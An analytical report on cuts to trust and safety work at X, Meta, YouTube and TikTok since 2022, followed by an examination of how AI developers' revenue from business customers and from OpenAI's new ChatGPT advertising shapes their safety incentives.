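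Who controls a company matters more than whether it is listed on a stock market. X became part of a listed company again in 2026, after xAI bought it and SpaceX bought xAI. Jacobs reports in *SpaceX files for record-breaking IPO with rockets, AI, and Mars ambitions* that Musk holds 85.1% of the votes. According to SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026), one class of shares carries ten votes per share and elects most of the board. Going by the share counts in SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), that class makes up 39% of the shares and 87% of the votes. Outside investors can now complain about X's revenue, but they can't outvote Musk, and X is a small part of what they own.

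An owner with voting control may still make concessions to advertisers. Zuckerberg also held a majority of the votes at Facebook in 2020, and he made concessions over a much smaller loss. The two men seem to have responded differently because they wanted different things. Before buying Twitter, Musk had promised looser moderation, which was one of his stated reasons for the purchase, and meeting advertisers' demands would have meant abandoning it. He was willing to hire an advertising executive and to keep advertisements away from labelled posts, neither of which required him to give up looser moderation.

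Musk's convictions therefore look like the best single explanation, with debt a strong second for the first two years. They explain the restored accounts and the shift from removal to labelling particularly well, but the staff cuts less well, because he made deep cuts across the whole company and had promised to fight spam, which takes engineers. Cost-cutting probably accounts for many of the job losses.

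Musk may also have judged that rehiring wouldn't bring advertisers back. Brands that left because of his posts had no obvious reason to return for a larger moderation team, and safety spending can meet the break-even condition only if it changes what advertisers do. Not rehiring would then have been commercially rational, although he had created much of the problem himself.

Regulators have had some success where advertisers failed. The European Union found X in breach of rules on transparency and researchers' access to data, and in July 2026 it accepted X's plan to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The plan should make harmful content on X easier to measure. But the Digital Services Act requires X to count its moderators without setting a minimum number, so X can comply while continuing to employ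 fewer than before.

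## Safety cuts at Meta, Google and other platforms since 2022

Other large platforms also cut safety work after 2022, though less drastically than X. Meta laid off thousands of people, and in January 2025 it ended fact-checking in the United States and loosened its rules on hate speech. YouTube relaxed its rules with less publicity. TikTok has 41% fewer moderators for the European Union than it had in 2024. The platforms mostly kept the tools that advertisers use and the procedures that European law requires.

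### General layoffs and cuts aimed at safety

Many safety workers lost their jobs in company-wide layoffs. Meta cut 11,000 jobs in November 2022 and announced another 10,000 cuts in March 2023, and Google cut 12,000 in January 2023. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) cites a count of more than 660,000 layoffs at technology companies worldwide since April 2022, when Musk announced his bid for Twitter.

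Neither Meta nor Google said how many of those jobs were in trust and safety. By February 2023, social media companies had cut hundreds of content moderation jobs, according to PYMNTS's *US Tech Layoffs Shrink ‘Trust & Safety’ Teams Endangering Compliance* (2023). Columbia Journalism Review's *Black in Moderation* says that Meta, Amazon and Alphabet "decimated" their teams after Musk's cuts at Twitter, but it is based on six interviews.

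*Considering Trust and Safety's Past, Present, and Future* (Jackson, 2025) includes a more cautious account from Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist who is now chief research officer of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit for trust and safety workers. As far as Allen could tell from limited information, the layoffs fell fairly evenly across each company, with two exceptions at Meta: the partnership teams and the user researchers. The researchers ran surveys and focus groups about people's bad experiences on the platform, and without them Meta would find it harder to notice harms that its software doesn't detect.

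Some cuts singled out safety work, and at least one came well before Musk bought Twitter. In early 2021, a few months after the advertiser boycott and the American election, Facebook reorganised its civic integrity team and, according to Allen, told roughly half its members that it had no more integrity jobs for them. In early 2023 Twitch, Amazon's livestreaming platform, laid off some of its trust and safety staff, according to Recruiting News Network's *Tech layoffs raise new alarms about how platforms protect users*.

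### What the European moderator counts show

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European law that made X publish its moderator numbers, also applies to other large platforms. The reports from TikTok and Meta give a very different picture.

| Staff | Earlier count | Later count | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok moderators for the EU | 6,354 (first half of 2024) | 3,738 (first half of 2026) | −41% |
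| Meta safety and security staff, worldwide | about 40,000 (2023) | about 40,000 (first half of 2025) | None reported |
| Meta reviewers for content that needs no particular language, worldwide | just under 2,000 (2023) | about 4,600 (first half of 2025) | More than doubled |
| Meta reviewers in 20 mainly European languages | 770 (2023) | 1,817 (first half of 2025) | +136%, but the counts differ in scope |

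According to Euronews (2024), TikTok's number was still rising slightly in early 2024, so its cuts came later than most. Its European audience has since grown to 189 million. Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review.

Meta (2023) reported that software made 94% of Facebook's removals of ordinary posts in Europe over five months of 2023, when Meta still employed about 15,000 reviewers worldwide. More than 40% of those removals were spam. Software can delete millions of easy cases while people decide the harder ones, so a high automated share doesn't prove that software has taken over the reviewers' work, or show how large the human team is.

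Meta's figures are harder to interpret. Its table for 2023 covers only people who reviewed "organic" content (ordinary posts, not advertisements). The table in Meta (2025) has no such limit, so it may include staff who review advertisements and sales listings. The number of German-language reviewers rose from 242 in 2023 to 406 in 2024 (PPC Land, *1,000 Meta staff process 61.4m content actions under EU's Digital Services Act*) and 635 in early 2025. Some of that increase may be real hiring. But the number of Spanish-language reviewers rose from 126 to 3,045, almost certainly because Meta began counting people who mainly review posts from Latin America. The last row of the table therefore excludes the four languages widely spoken outside Europe (English, French, Portuguese and Spanish).

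The total of 40,000 is also a weak measure, because it is rounded so heavily that several thousand jobs could be lost without changing it. The European reports contain no sign of a large cut to Meta's reviewers by mid-2025.

Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. Social Media Today's undated article *Does X now have a lot fewer moderators than other apps* gives one moderator for every 17,600 European users at Meta, 22,586 at TikTok and 60,249 at X. Meta's figure appears to be its European users divided by all 15,000 of its reviewers worldwide, which makes Meta look far better staffed than it is. On the 2026 figures, TikTok has about one moderator for every 50,600 users.

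The Digital Services Act now requires platforms to use a common template for their reports, and they published the first of these in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. The template will help with later comparisons but won't make the figures from 2022 to 2025, when most of the cuts happened, easier to compare. INACH, a network of groups that oppose online hate, also found that the reports varied considerably in completeness and that Meta combined illegal hate speech with other kinds of illegal content.

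### Meta's changes of January 2025

On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to the presidency, Zuckerberg announced the end of Meta's American fact-checking programme. For eight years, independent journalists had rated suspect posts, and Meta had shown the ones they rated false to fewer people. Meta replaced the programme with Community Notes, which launched in March 2025, according to EMARKETER. In this system, modelled on X's, users write corrections that appear only if people who usually disagree find them helpful. A note adds information to a false post but doesn't limit how many people see the post.

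Meta also narrowed its rules on hate speech, which it renamed "hateful conduct". The new rules, which applied worldwide, allowed users to call gay or transgender people mentally ill, for example, and dropped a ban on comparing women to household objects. Meta stopped scanning for many less serious violations, relying on user complaints instead, and said it would move safety teams from California to Texas.

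Joel Kaplan, Meta's new policy chief, gave the company's reasons in interviews and a blog post. He said the fact-checkers had shown political bias and that the rules had become too restrictive on subjects such as immigration and gender. He argued that people should be able to say on Facebook what they can say on television or in Congress, according to Axios' *Meta eliminating fact-checking to combat "censorship"* (2025). Kaplan also estimated that 10% to 20% of Meta's removals might be mistakes. Zuckerberg accepted a trade-off in which more harmful content might spread, according to City AM's *Zuckerberg’s Meta drops fact checking filters in return to ‘free speech’*.

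Meta's European data support the complaint about mistakes. In the 2023 reporting period, Facebook users appealed against 442,325 removals for hate speech, and Meta restored the post in 40% of those cases. Meta also later restored 10.7% of the English-language posts that its software acted on automatically in the first half of 2025, 18.5% of the German ones and 23.1% of the Italian ones. Meta warns that these rates are only a rough guide to accuracy, since some posts are restored for reasons other than error and some errors are never corrected.

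A high error rate is a reason to remove posts more accurately, but it doesn't explain why Meta chose to allow some insults it had previously banned. Jackson (2025) points out in *A Realist Perspective on Trust & Safety* that it doesn't matter whether Meta can detect hate speech if its policies permit it. The case for loosening the rules depends on the value of free expression, and reasonable people disagree about where a private company should draw the line. Jackson also says Meta's own surveys cast doubt on the idea that users wanted looser rules, because people largely reported wanting to see less harmful content.

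Removals for hate speech had begun to fall before the new rules. Facebook removed 2.8 million posts for hate speech in Europe in five months of 2023, but PPC Land reports 1.15 million for Meta's 2024 reporting period. Hate speech appeals then fell to 197,216 in the first half of 2025, although total appeals over ordinary posts rose. The simplest explanation is that Meta was already enforcing its hate speech rules less often, though there may have been less hate speech to remove, or Meta may have changed how it classified posts.

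Meta restored the post in only 12% of hate speech appeals in 2025. The removals it still made may have been more accurate, or Meta may have become less willing to reverse them. The median time to decide appeals by posters and account owners fell from 28.1 hours to 0.9, which suggests that software now handles many of them.

Meta's first quarterly report after the changes showed that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half from the previous quarter, while bullying and violent content on Facebook had risen slightly. Later figures may be hard to compare with these. In its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta said it was deploying more advanced AI to enforce its rules and would also use AI to measure how common violating content is.

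### How advertisers responded

No boycott on the scale of 2020 followed. In late January 2025 Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, told analysts that the company had seen no noticeable effect on advertisers' spending. Meta's advertising revenue grew 16% year over year in the first quarter, 21% in the second and 26% in the third. Some brands may have left quietly, and revenue might have grown faster without the new rules, but any loss was too small to stop revenue from growing. Jackson notes that Meta's share price reached a record high after the announcement.

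Advertisers also had less reason to object, because Meta kept the measures that protected them. They could still use its inventory filter, a placement control with three settings, and Meta continued to demonetise content. In the first half of 2025, Facebook restricted the income from 893,650 pieces of content in the European Union, including 150,071 for "tragedy or conflict" and 44,545 for a "debated social issue". Software made all of these decisions. Meta's rules for users could therefore start to allow a post attacking immigrants that a cautious advertiser would still find unacceptable.

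Placement controls don't always work. In late 2023, the dating company Match Group and some other advertisers stopped promoting their brands on Meta's platforms after their advertisements appeared between short videos sexualising children, according to *The Unbearably High Cost of Cutting Trust & Safety Corners* (Motyl and Ellingson, 2024). Like the brands that left YouTube in 2017, they were reacting to where their own advertisements appeared. Brands evidently minded the new hate speech rules less, though these changed the platform for everyone.

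### YouTube's looser rules

In June 2023 YouTube stopped removing false claims that fraud had decided the 2020 American presidential election. In December 2024 it told reviewers they could leave up videos it considered to be in the public interest, such as those about elections or immigration, if no more than half of the video broke its rules. The previous limit was a quarter. The New York Times reported the change in June 2025.

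YouTube said that what counts as the public interest changes over time and that it still aimed to protect free expression. It has a reasonable case for keeping a recording of a public meeting online, since deleting it would also hide what officials said. But under the new test the false claims stay up too. In September 2025 Alphabet told Congress that YouTube would let creators return if they were banned under Covid and election rules it had since dropped.

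Outsiders can't tell how many reviewers Google has shed since its 2017 pledge. Google told Australia's eSafety commissioner that its moderators covered about 80 languages in the year to February 2024, but the number of languages doesn't show how many moderators it had.

### What the law kept in place

The DSA requires the largest platforms to let users report illegal content and appeal against decisions. The platforms must also assess and take steps to reduce the risks their services create, and undergo an independent audit every year. A company that breaks the law can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide revenue. These legal minimums are substantial, but many concern procedure, and they cover only part of what platforms used to do voluntarily.

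European law may have helped preserve Meta's fact-checking programme in Europe. Meta still showed European users fewer of the posts that fact-checkers had rated false, and in the first half of 2025 it received 207,579 complaints about this practice on Facebook. Tech Policy Press' *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA* found that Meta's risk report still included fact-checking, though with less emphasis than the year before. European law doesn't specifically require fact-checking, but dropping it would have made it harder for Meta to show that it was reducing risks. Meta initially ended the programme only in the United States, so the law may not be the only reason it survived in Europe.

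Meta applied its new hate speech rules in Europe too, so the law there protects users only from illegal posts, a narrow category in practice. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) counts 741,820 legal notices about YouTube content in six months. Copyright accounted for 57% of them, and hate and harassment for about 1%. In the same period, Facebook closed 108.7 million accounts in Europe under its own rules but suspended none under the DSA's provision on users who repeatedly post manifestly illegal content.

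European users can take a dispute with a platform to an independent body, but the decisions aren't binding. These bodies sent Meta 491 decisions about Facebook in the first half of 2025 and ruled against the company in 295. Meta reported carrying out the decision in 32% of disputes.

*Rights without reach* (2025), by the German non-profit HateAid, tested how platforms handled reports of illegal content. It found that Meta's platforms were removing less of it than before, while YouTube had the lowest removal rates. X had high removal rates despite its deep cuts to moderation staff. Staff numbers therefore don't predict how well a platform responds to legal reports, perhaps because a company can direct its remaining staff towards the cases that carry a legal penalty.

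Regulators have begun to enforce these duties. The European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's systems for reporting illegal content and challenging decisions didn't comply with the Digital Services Act, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. In July 2026 it also preliminarily found that TikTok's accounts for minors weren't safe enough, according to IDPC's *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026).

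### Whether compliance replaced voluntary work

Citron and Waldman (2026), in *The Evolution of Trust and Safety*, argue that the trust and safety profession is becoming a compliance function rather than collapsing. Danielle Citron, a law professor, had advised technology companies on online abuse for years. In 2009 she helped Del Harvey, then one of only two people at Twitter working on spam and abuse. Citron says companies put far more money into the work around 2014, after harassment campaigns against women in gaming and the theft of celebrities' nude photographs drew wide attention, and advertisers complained that their ads appeared beside rape threats. By the mid-2010s, the largest companies had hundreds of employees and thousands of contractors doing this work.

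In this account, trust and safety at its best involved people across a company, including product designers, who might change a feature before anyone used it to harass people. A compliance department instead works out what the law requires and passes its answer to managers and engineers, who each interpret it in terms of their own jobs. Ari Waldman, Citron's co-author, compares this to a game of telephone. The company may complete all its paperwork without making the product safer. Citron and Waldman think the shift to compliance would have been harmful even without the layoffs.

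Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, argues in *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025) that the DSA drew companies' attention towards compliance in Europe, while they could relax in the United States, where the law demands much less. Companies did less voluntary work but kept doing what the law required.

One practitioner at a large platform objected in Platformer's *Trust and safety workers on why they're not speaking out* (2025) that the law raises the minimum standard but leaves companies free to do more, and that they will do so again if the market and politics favour it. Jackson (2025), in *Is Trust & Safety Dead, or Just Evolving?*, doubts that compliance caused the recent harms and blames companies' lack of concern about the consequences.

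Jackson's objection is persuasive about Meta. If compliance had displaced voluntary work, Meta should have cut most where it had the most compliance work, but it dropped fact-checking in the country where the law required least. Citron and Waldman are more convincing about what happens inside the teams that remain. The law has also created new work. Trust and safety staff told Newton in 2025 that their jobs were mostly the same, and that they were now building systems to check users' ages and detect adults grooming children.

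### What practitioners report

Interviews with practitioners support the idea that safety teams have lost influence, though most of the studies are small. Researchers at the University of Washington interviewed 20 people for *The End of Trust and Safety?*, published in April 2025. One interviewee thought companies were "trying to test the boundaries of how little moderation they can do" around elections. Others still believed that safety work paid for itself. One argued that Coca-Cola would never advertise beside a white supremacist's post, which is as much a reason to fund ad placement controls as to fund moderators.

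Weigl and Bodó interviewed 19 people for *Trust and Safety* and concluded that many companies were giving safety work a lower priority and that staff lacked the authority and resources to do it properly. Blackwell held workshops with 33 practitioners from technology companies and civil society, who described chronic underinvestment and business incentives that conflicted with users' safety.

*I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From* (Shulruff and Menking, 2026), the largest recent study, analysed interviews with 47 current and former practitioners. It found people who cared about protecting users and had a lot of responsibility but limited autonomy. An earlier study by Denyer Willis, based on 64 interviews, concluded that practitioners were mainly concerned with protecting their companies.

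None of these samples was random. Shulruff and Menking recruited people at events and through other participants, and all but two interviewees still worked in the technology industry, so the study largely misses people who had left it. They finished interviewing in July 2024, before Meta's changes. These studies are good evidence of how the work feels to the people who do it, but they can't show how much of that work has disappeared.

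### Why the platforms cut back

Cost cutting best explains the layoffs of 2022 and 2023, which affected nearly every kind of employee. It doesn't explain Meta's new hate speech rules, because changing a definition saves little money, and by 2025 Meta was growing quickly and spending enormous sums on AI.

Automation may explain more of the cuts at TikTok, which came later. TikTok was still removing a huge number of videos with fewer moderators, but the removal figures don't include what the software missed. Software is also cheaper than people, so a company could switch to it even if it did the job less well.

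Politics is the most likely main cause of Meta's January 2025 changes. Kaplan, a prominent Republican, had replaced Nick Clegg as policy chief the week before, and Meta had pledged $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. Zuckerberg cited the political environment after the election (Sanders and Catalanello, 2025, *Meta ending third-party fact-checking partnership with US partners, including PolitiFact*). Republicans in Congress had spent years accusing platforms of censorship.

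Zuckerberg may also have meant what he said about free expression, which he had defended in a 2019 speech. He had started to retreat from fact-checking before the election. In August 2024 he told Congress that Meta no longer limited the reach of American posts while they waited for a fact-checker. Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* identifies this as the first step towards ending the programme. Political pressure was already building by then, so it could still have been a cause.

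Meta openly copied Community Notes from X, but X's finances can't have been the attraction. Jackson wrote in July 2025 that X seemed to have recovered, yet most of its lost advertising revenue had not returned. Other executives could learn from Musk that a platform could survive deep safety cuts. Meta followed his example selectively, keeping its reviewers and avoiding a fight with advertisers.

Employees had also lost influence. In 2020, during a call with Trump about one of Trump's posts, Zuckerberg said "I have a staff problem", meaning that Facebook's workers were pressing him to act. Many of those workers were gone by 2023, and the rest had seen how easily the company could dismiss them.

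Weaker pressure from advertisers probably didn't cause Meta's changes, but it meant that they carried little financial risk. GARM had closed five months before Meta's announcement, and X was suing advertisers. Even the 2020 boycott had left Facebook almost unharmed, so the company had little to fear from less organised advertisers in 2025.

Users could still give platforms a commercial reason to pay for safety. Motyl and Ellingson describe experiments in which Meta withheld some protections against harmful content from a share of its users for at least two years. Many of those users became less active or left, while the best-protected users became more active over time. The benefit was slow to appear, and Meta often resisted protections that reduced activity in the short term. A company has to keep asking people about their bad experiences to notice such a benefit, and Meta's layoffs hit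 the researchers who did that especially hard.

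## Who pays AI developers, and the arrival of advertising in ChatGPT

Social media companies get most of their income from advertisers. Anthropic sells no advertising, and OpenAI, which began selling it in ChatGPT in February 2026, now gets about 6% of its revenue that way. Both companies depend far more on businesses and individuals who pay to use their models, and whose reasons for leaving differ from those of advertisers.

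### Where the money comes from

AI developers mostly charge by use or by subscription. A software company that builds Anthropic's model, Claude, into its product pays according to how much text the model reads and writes. A subscriber pays a fixed price every month. Many businesses pay both ways, with a fee for each employee plus usage charges, so subscription income comes from businesses as well as individuals.

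The best figures for Anthropic come from the prospectus for its stock market listing, which it amended on 2 November 2026. According to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, usage fees brought in $26.3 billion in the first nine months of the year, or 79% of revenue. Subscriptions brought in the other $6.9 billion.

OpenAI is still private and publishes less. Its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, compared with about $17 billion at Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), though the two companies have historically counted revenue differently. In March, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said about 60% of revenue came from consumers and 40% from businesses, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Touts Early Advertising Win After Buzzkill Cutbacks*.

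The 6% figure for advertising is the ratio of two annualised rates, which project recent sales over a full year. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a reprint from the Wall Street Journal, puts OpenAI's total annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November and its advertising at $3 billion. The $50 billion may not include advertising, but the share is about 6% either way.

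Unlike both, Google has a large advertising business that can pay for its Gemini models. It sells more than $80 billion of advertising a quarter, over 100 times OpenAI's current rate. A customer who drops Gemini over a scandal therefore takes away little of the money that funds it.

### A few very large customers

Five customers supplied about 25% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion each on average. At Facebook in 2020, the 100 largest advertisers together supplied 16%. If one of Anthropic's five left, the company would lose about 5% of its revenue on average, which is roughly the largest share of quarterly revenue that Facebook could have lost to the entire 2020 boycott.

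Anthropic has become less dependent on its largest customers as it has grown. In 2025 its two biggest customers each accounted for 12% of revenue, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026), but in 2026 no customer has accounted for more than 10%. More than 11,900 customers each paid at least $100,000 in the year to September, and together they supplied 74% of revenue. The remaining 40 million or so customers paid about $230 each on average.

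These figures leave out Anthropic's dependence on cloud companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their cloud services, and those sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, as Alba, Torrence and Day (2026) report in *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue*. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. Anthropic evidently counts the final buyer as the customer, since otherwise at least one of the three would exceed 10%. A cloud company that stopped selling Claude could do more damage than any single customer, at least until buyers found another way to buy it. But all three have invested in Anthropic, so they would also hurt their own investments.

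### What paying customers can see

A business that pays to use a model can see how well it does the business's tasks, how much it costs and how often it fails, but not what the developer's other customers do with the same model. If a criminal uses Claude to write fraudulent emails, a software company that uses Claude to find bugs will learn of it only from the news, and the fraud won't affect how well the company's own product works.

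A bank that uses Claude to check contracts also doesn't risk its name appearing beside a criminal's conversation, whereas a bank that advertised on YouTube in 2017 could find its logo on an extremist's video. The bank has much more reason to worry about a chatbot it offers to its own customers, because an abusive or false answer would embarrass it directly. Business buyers therefore care strongly about some kinds of safety, mostly those that affect their own staff and customers.

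About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). These subscribers can see their own conversations and what the press reports. Each can cancel without a finance department's approval, but one cancellation makes no real difference to OpenAI.

Many businesses can also leave fairly easily. Many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time, according to Muppidi and Hirsch in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*. Sacra reports that Anthropic had contracts for $13.8 billion of future revenue at the end of September, less than it had earned in the previous three months. Companies often use both Anthropic and OpenAI and shift work between them when a new release changes which model is better.

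A poll of 500 American executives by the automation company Zapier seems to point the other way. ITPro reports that 47% of the businesses would stop functioning properly if their main AI supplier shut off its service the next day. But a company that can change suppliers over a few months may still be helpless if the service disappears overnight.

Large AI customers therefore have more power over their supplier than Facebook's advertisers had in 2020. Anthropic would also find a loss of revenue hard to absorb, because its contracts require it to pay $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September, mostly for computing power. But these customers have no obvious reason to use their power on behalf of strangers.

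### How ChatGPT's advertising works

OpenAI announced on 16 January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, and the first appeared in the United States on 9 February. They run below the answers for adults on the free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan. OpenAI labels them and says they don't influence the answers.

An advertiser can describe the conversations it wants to appear in, but can't choose specific ones. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*, a model reads the conversation and writes search queries based on what the user might want to buy. If someone asks about a trip to Yosemite and then about a shoe brand, the query might be "shoes appropriate for hiking trip". The system uses the query to find suitable advertisements, scores them and enters the best in an auction. Sometimes it shows no advertisement.

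At first OpenAI sold ChatGPT ads only to large advertisers. AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were* gives the minimum commitment as $200,000 and lists WPP, Omnicom and Dentsu among the participants. All three had helped write the 2018 brand safety standard, but this time OpenAI set many of the terms. It asked test advertisers to submit their public statements about the programme for approval, according to Digiday's *'Being very careful'*.

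In May OpenAI opened a self-service system to small businesses. By 31 August it had tens of thousands of advertisers and an annualised advertising revenue of $1 billion, up from $100 million in March. In *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), OpenAI added that small and medium-sized businesses made up a "material share" of the business, and that in most campaigns advertisers paid for clicks or other measurable results.

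ChatGPT's advertising has thus moved within months towards the mix of advertisers that protected Facebook in 2020. A shortage of ad space also protects it. Advertisers complain that they want to spend more on ChatGPT than its ad space allows, according to Digiday's *OpenAI moves to make ChatGPT ads more measurable*, so if one leaves, another will probably take its place in the auction.

If every advertiser left ChatGPT, OpenAI would lose only about 6% of its current revenue. Facebook probably lost about 1% of its advertising for one quarter in 2020. If ChatGPT lost 1% of its advertising for a whole year, OpenAI would lose $30 million, or 0.06% of its annualised revenue.

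OpenAI may still respond to advertisers for the sake of future income, as Google probably did in 2017. OpenAI lost $10.9 billion on its operations in the third quarter and hopes to list on the stock market in 2027. More than 90% of ChatGPT's users don't pay, and advertising brings in less than $3 a year for each of them. A Go subscriber in the United States pays $96 a year, so the company has a lot of room to earn more from free users.

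### Whether the brand safety measures make the model safer

OpenAI has kept advertisements out of some conversations since the launch. Its *Ad policies* (2026), last updated on 20 November, divide these conversations into two groups. One, "brand-unsafe contexts", includes hateful content, political campaigning, requests for help with hacking or fraud, and conversations centred on wars or disasters. Many of these categories resemble those in GARM's old standard.

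"Sensitive user contexts" have more to do with the person using ChatGPT. OpenAI says it won't advertise to someone who is talking about grief, a serious illness or losing their home, or who shows signs of unhealthy emotional dependence on the chatbot. This benefits vulnerable people by sparing them a sales pitch at a bad moment, but it doesn't change what ChatGPT tells them. A grieving user could still get terrible advice.

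The exclusions could affect the model indirectly. When YouTube demonetises a video, the creator bears most of the loss. ChatGPT writes its own answers, so OpenAI bears the whole loss when it leaves a conversation without advertising. This slightly weakens its incentive to prolong conversations with emotionally dependent users, though such users may see advertisements in their other conversations. It also gives OpenAI a small reason to prefer topics that can carry advertising, such as shoes, over topics that can't, such as war. OpenAI says that advertising has no influence on answers. If so, neither incentive should affect them, but outsiders would find this hard to verify.

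Negative Phrases, a tool that OpenAI made more widely available in October, lets an advertiser list words it doesn't want near its advertisement. An airline might list "plane crash". The list doesn't affect the conversation itself, and an advertiser with a different list can take the space. Only "qualifying" advertisers can use the tool, according to *Ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's guide for advertisers. Word lists also produce crude errors, as creators on YouTube found.

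On 5 October OpenAI also announced pilots with DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science, the firms that rate news pages and videos for advertisers. The firms will examine how OpenAI applies its brand safety standards "in a controlled testing environment, without accessing private user conversations", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Linking Visual Ads With ChatGPT Images* (2026). They could run test conversations and check whether the system withholds ads where it should.

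Withholding real conversations from the two firms helps protect users' privacy, but it limits what the pilots can establish. A system may do well on a tester's examples and badly on the strange things that a billion people type. The pilots will also assess where advertisements appear, so a conversation in which ChatGPT explains how to hurt someone counts as a success if it carries no advertisement.

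All of these measures change where advertisements appear without changing the model. OpenAI also trains ChatGPT to refuse some dangerous requests, but it began doing so long before it had advertisers.

### Why a bad placement is harder to discover

In 2017 The Times found the Mercedes advertisement by looking at public YouTube videos. ChatGPT conversations are private, and advertisers receive only totals, such as how many people saw or clicked on an advertisement. Vijaye Raji, a senior OpenAI executive, has said that advertisers shouldn't expect reports on the prompts behind their advertisements. An advertiser that uses Negative Phrases therefore has to trust OpenAI that they work.

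A scandal could still begin with a user's screenshot or a transcript that comes out in court. Journalists can run their own tests, but OpenAI could reply that they had provoked the result, as X did when it sued Media Matters. Private conversations are probably less likely to cause a scandal than public videos with the same amount of harmful content.

### What advertisers have asked for

Advertisers' main complaints about ChatGPT are that they can't measure results properly and that there are too few ad formats and too little ad space, according to Digiday. None of these complaints is about how the model behaves. OpenAI's October announcement dealt with the first two by adding more ways to measure sales and image advertisements, alongside the brand safety tools. Marketing Brew's *OpenAI rolls out new visual ad format, measurement tools for ChatGPT ads* reports that advertisers had been asking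 for the measurement tools.

Some of the pressure is for fewer restrictions. OpenAI first kept ads away from sensitive or regulated subjects and planned to "expand responsibly" into them later. In April it stopped automatically excluding conversations about medicine, law and money, according to Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals*. OpenAI said the new rule was more precise and would allow ads beside, for example, a general question about exercise or budgeting. That seems reasonable, and the November policy still excludes serious personal health and money problems. But the original rule lasted only about two months, and the advertising agency Havas has since pushed OpenAI to accept ads from drug companies.

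Financial companies have been more careful. Amy Winger of the agency VML described them as "curious with a big dose of caution", partly because ChatGPT might make big financial decisions too automatic. This is the closest any of these advertisers came to raising a concern about the chatbot's effect on its users. VML's financial clients held off for the time being.

OpenAI has promised more than its advertisers have requested. Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* reports that Samantha Jacobson, an OpenAI vice-president, told an advertising conference in October that the company would protect consumer trust even at the expense of revenue. It has a plausible motive, since people who stop trusting ChatGPT may cancel their subscriptions, which earn OpenAI far more than advertising does. But a researcher who resigned after the company announced the advertisements argued that people's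 private confessions to ChatGPT created a potential for manipulation that nobody yet had the tools to prevent.

Anthropic saw a commercial opportunity in the same worry and promised in a Super Bowl advertisement that Claude would stay ad-free. The promise cost it little, because it had no advertising income to lose.

### What business buyers have asked for

The clearest case of business customers changing a developer's safety practice is a dispute over data retention. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping the prompts and answers of customers using its most capable models for at least 30 days. Such records help a developer investigate past misuse, such as a hacking attempt. Some businesses had zero data retention contracts, under which Anthropic doesn't store these records, and had to give up that protection to use the new models. To limit the risk to customers, Anthropic logged all access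 to the data and deleted it automatically after 30 days unless its safety systems had flagged it or the law required Anthropic to keep it.

Many businesses refused to use the new public model, Fable 5, on these terms. Anthropic acknowledged in August that the rule would be unpopular with customers used to zero retention, and on 2 September it backed down. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that a new system will eventually give customers the privacy of zero retention. OpenAI had already adopted zero retention, so customers had an alternative.

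Anthropic dropped the old rule under pressure from customers who wanted security for their own data. They had good reason to object, since a supplier that stores a company's secrets can leak them. But the records were meant partly to protect other people, such as the targets of a hacker using Claude, who weren't Anthropic's customers and had no say. Those people lose nothing if the new system detects misuse as well as the old rule did, but Anthropic had published few technical details when it announced the change, so it is too early to tell whether it does.

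Reliability matters to buyers for similar reasons. In the summer of 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its top models, and Anthropic could comply in time only by switching those models off for everyone. Jan Karstens, technology chief at the software company Avantra, told ITPro that teams that had planned for the loss of a supplier "barely noticed", while everyone else had to scramble. ITPro's interviewees concluded that companies should ask suppliers about their own dependencies and how much notice they would give of changes.

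Customers also shift a lot of spending because of cost and quality. In June corporate customers were complaining about their AI bills, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), and 40% of nearly 1,000 companies surveyed by the consultancy Bain reported cost savings of less than 10% from AI. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* attributes mainly to weaker models and partly to Fable's retention rule. OpenAI's revenue then stalled in October and November, largely because of the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2. The contract software company Spellbook moved much of its spending from Anthropic to OpenAI for another reason, after Anthropic launched a competing product.

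None of these buyers left because a model had harmed somebody outside the company. That is weak evidence, because the cases come from news coverage, not a survey of purchasing decisions. Some companies may quietly reject suppliers with a bad safety record, and government customers have their own demands. Anthropic lists reputational harm from its models among the risks to investors, so it doesn't assume customers would ignore a disaster.

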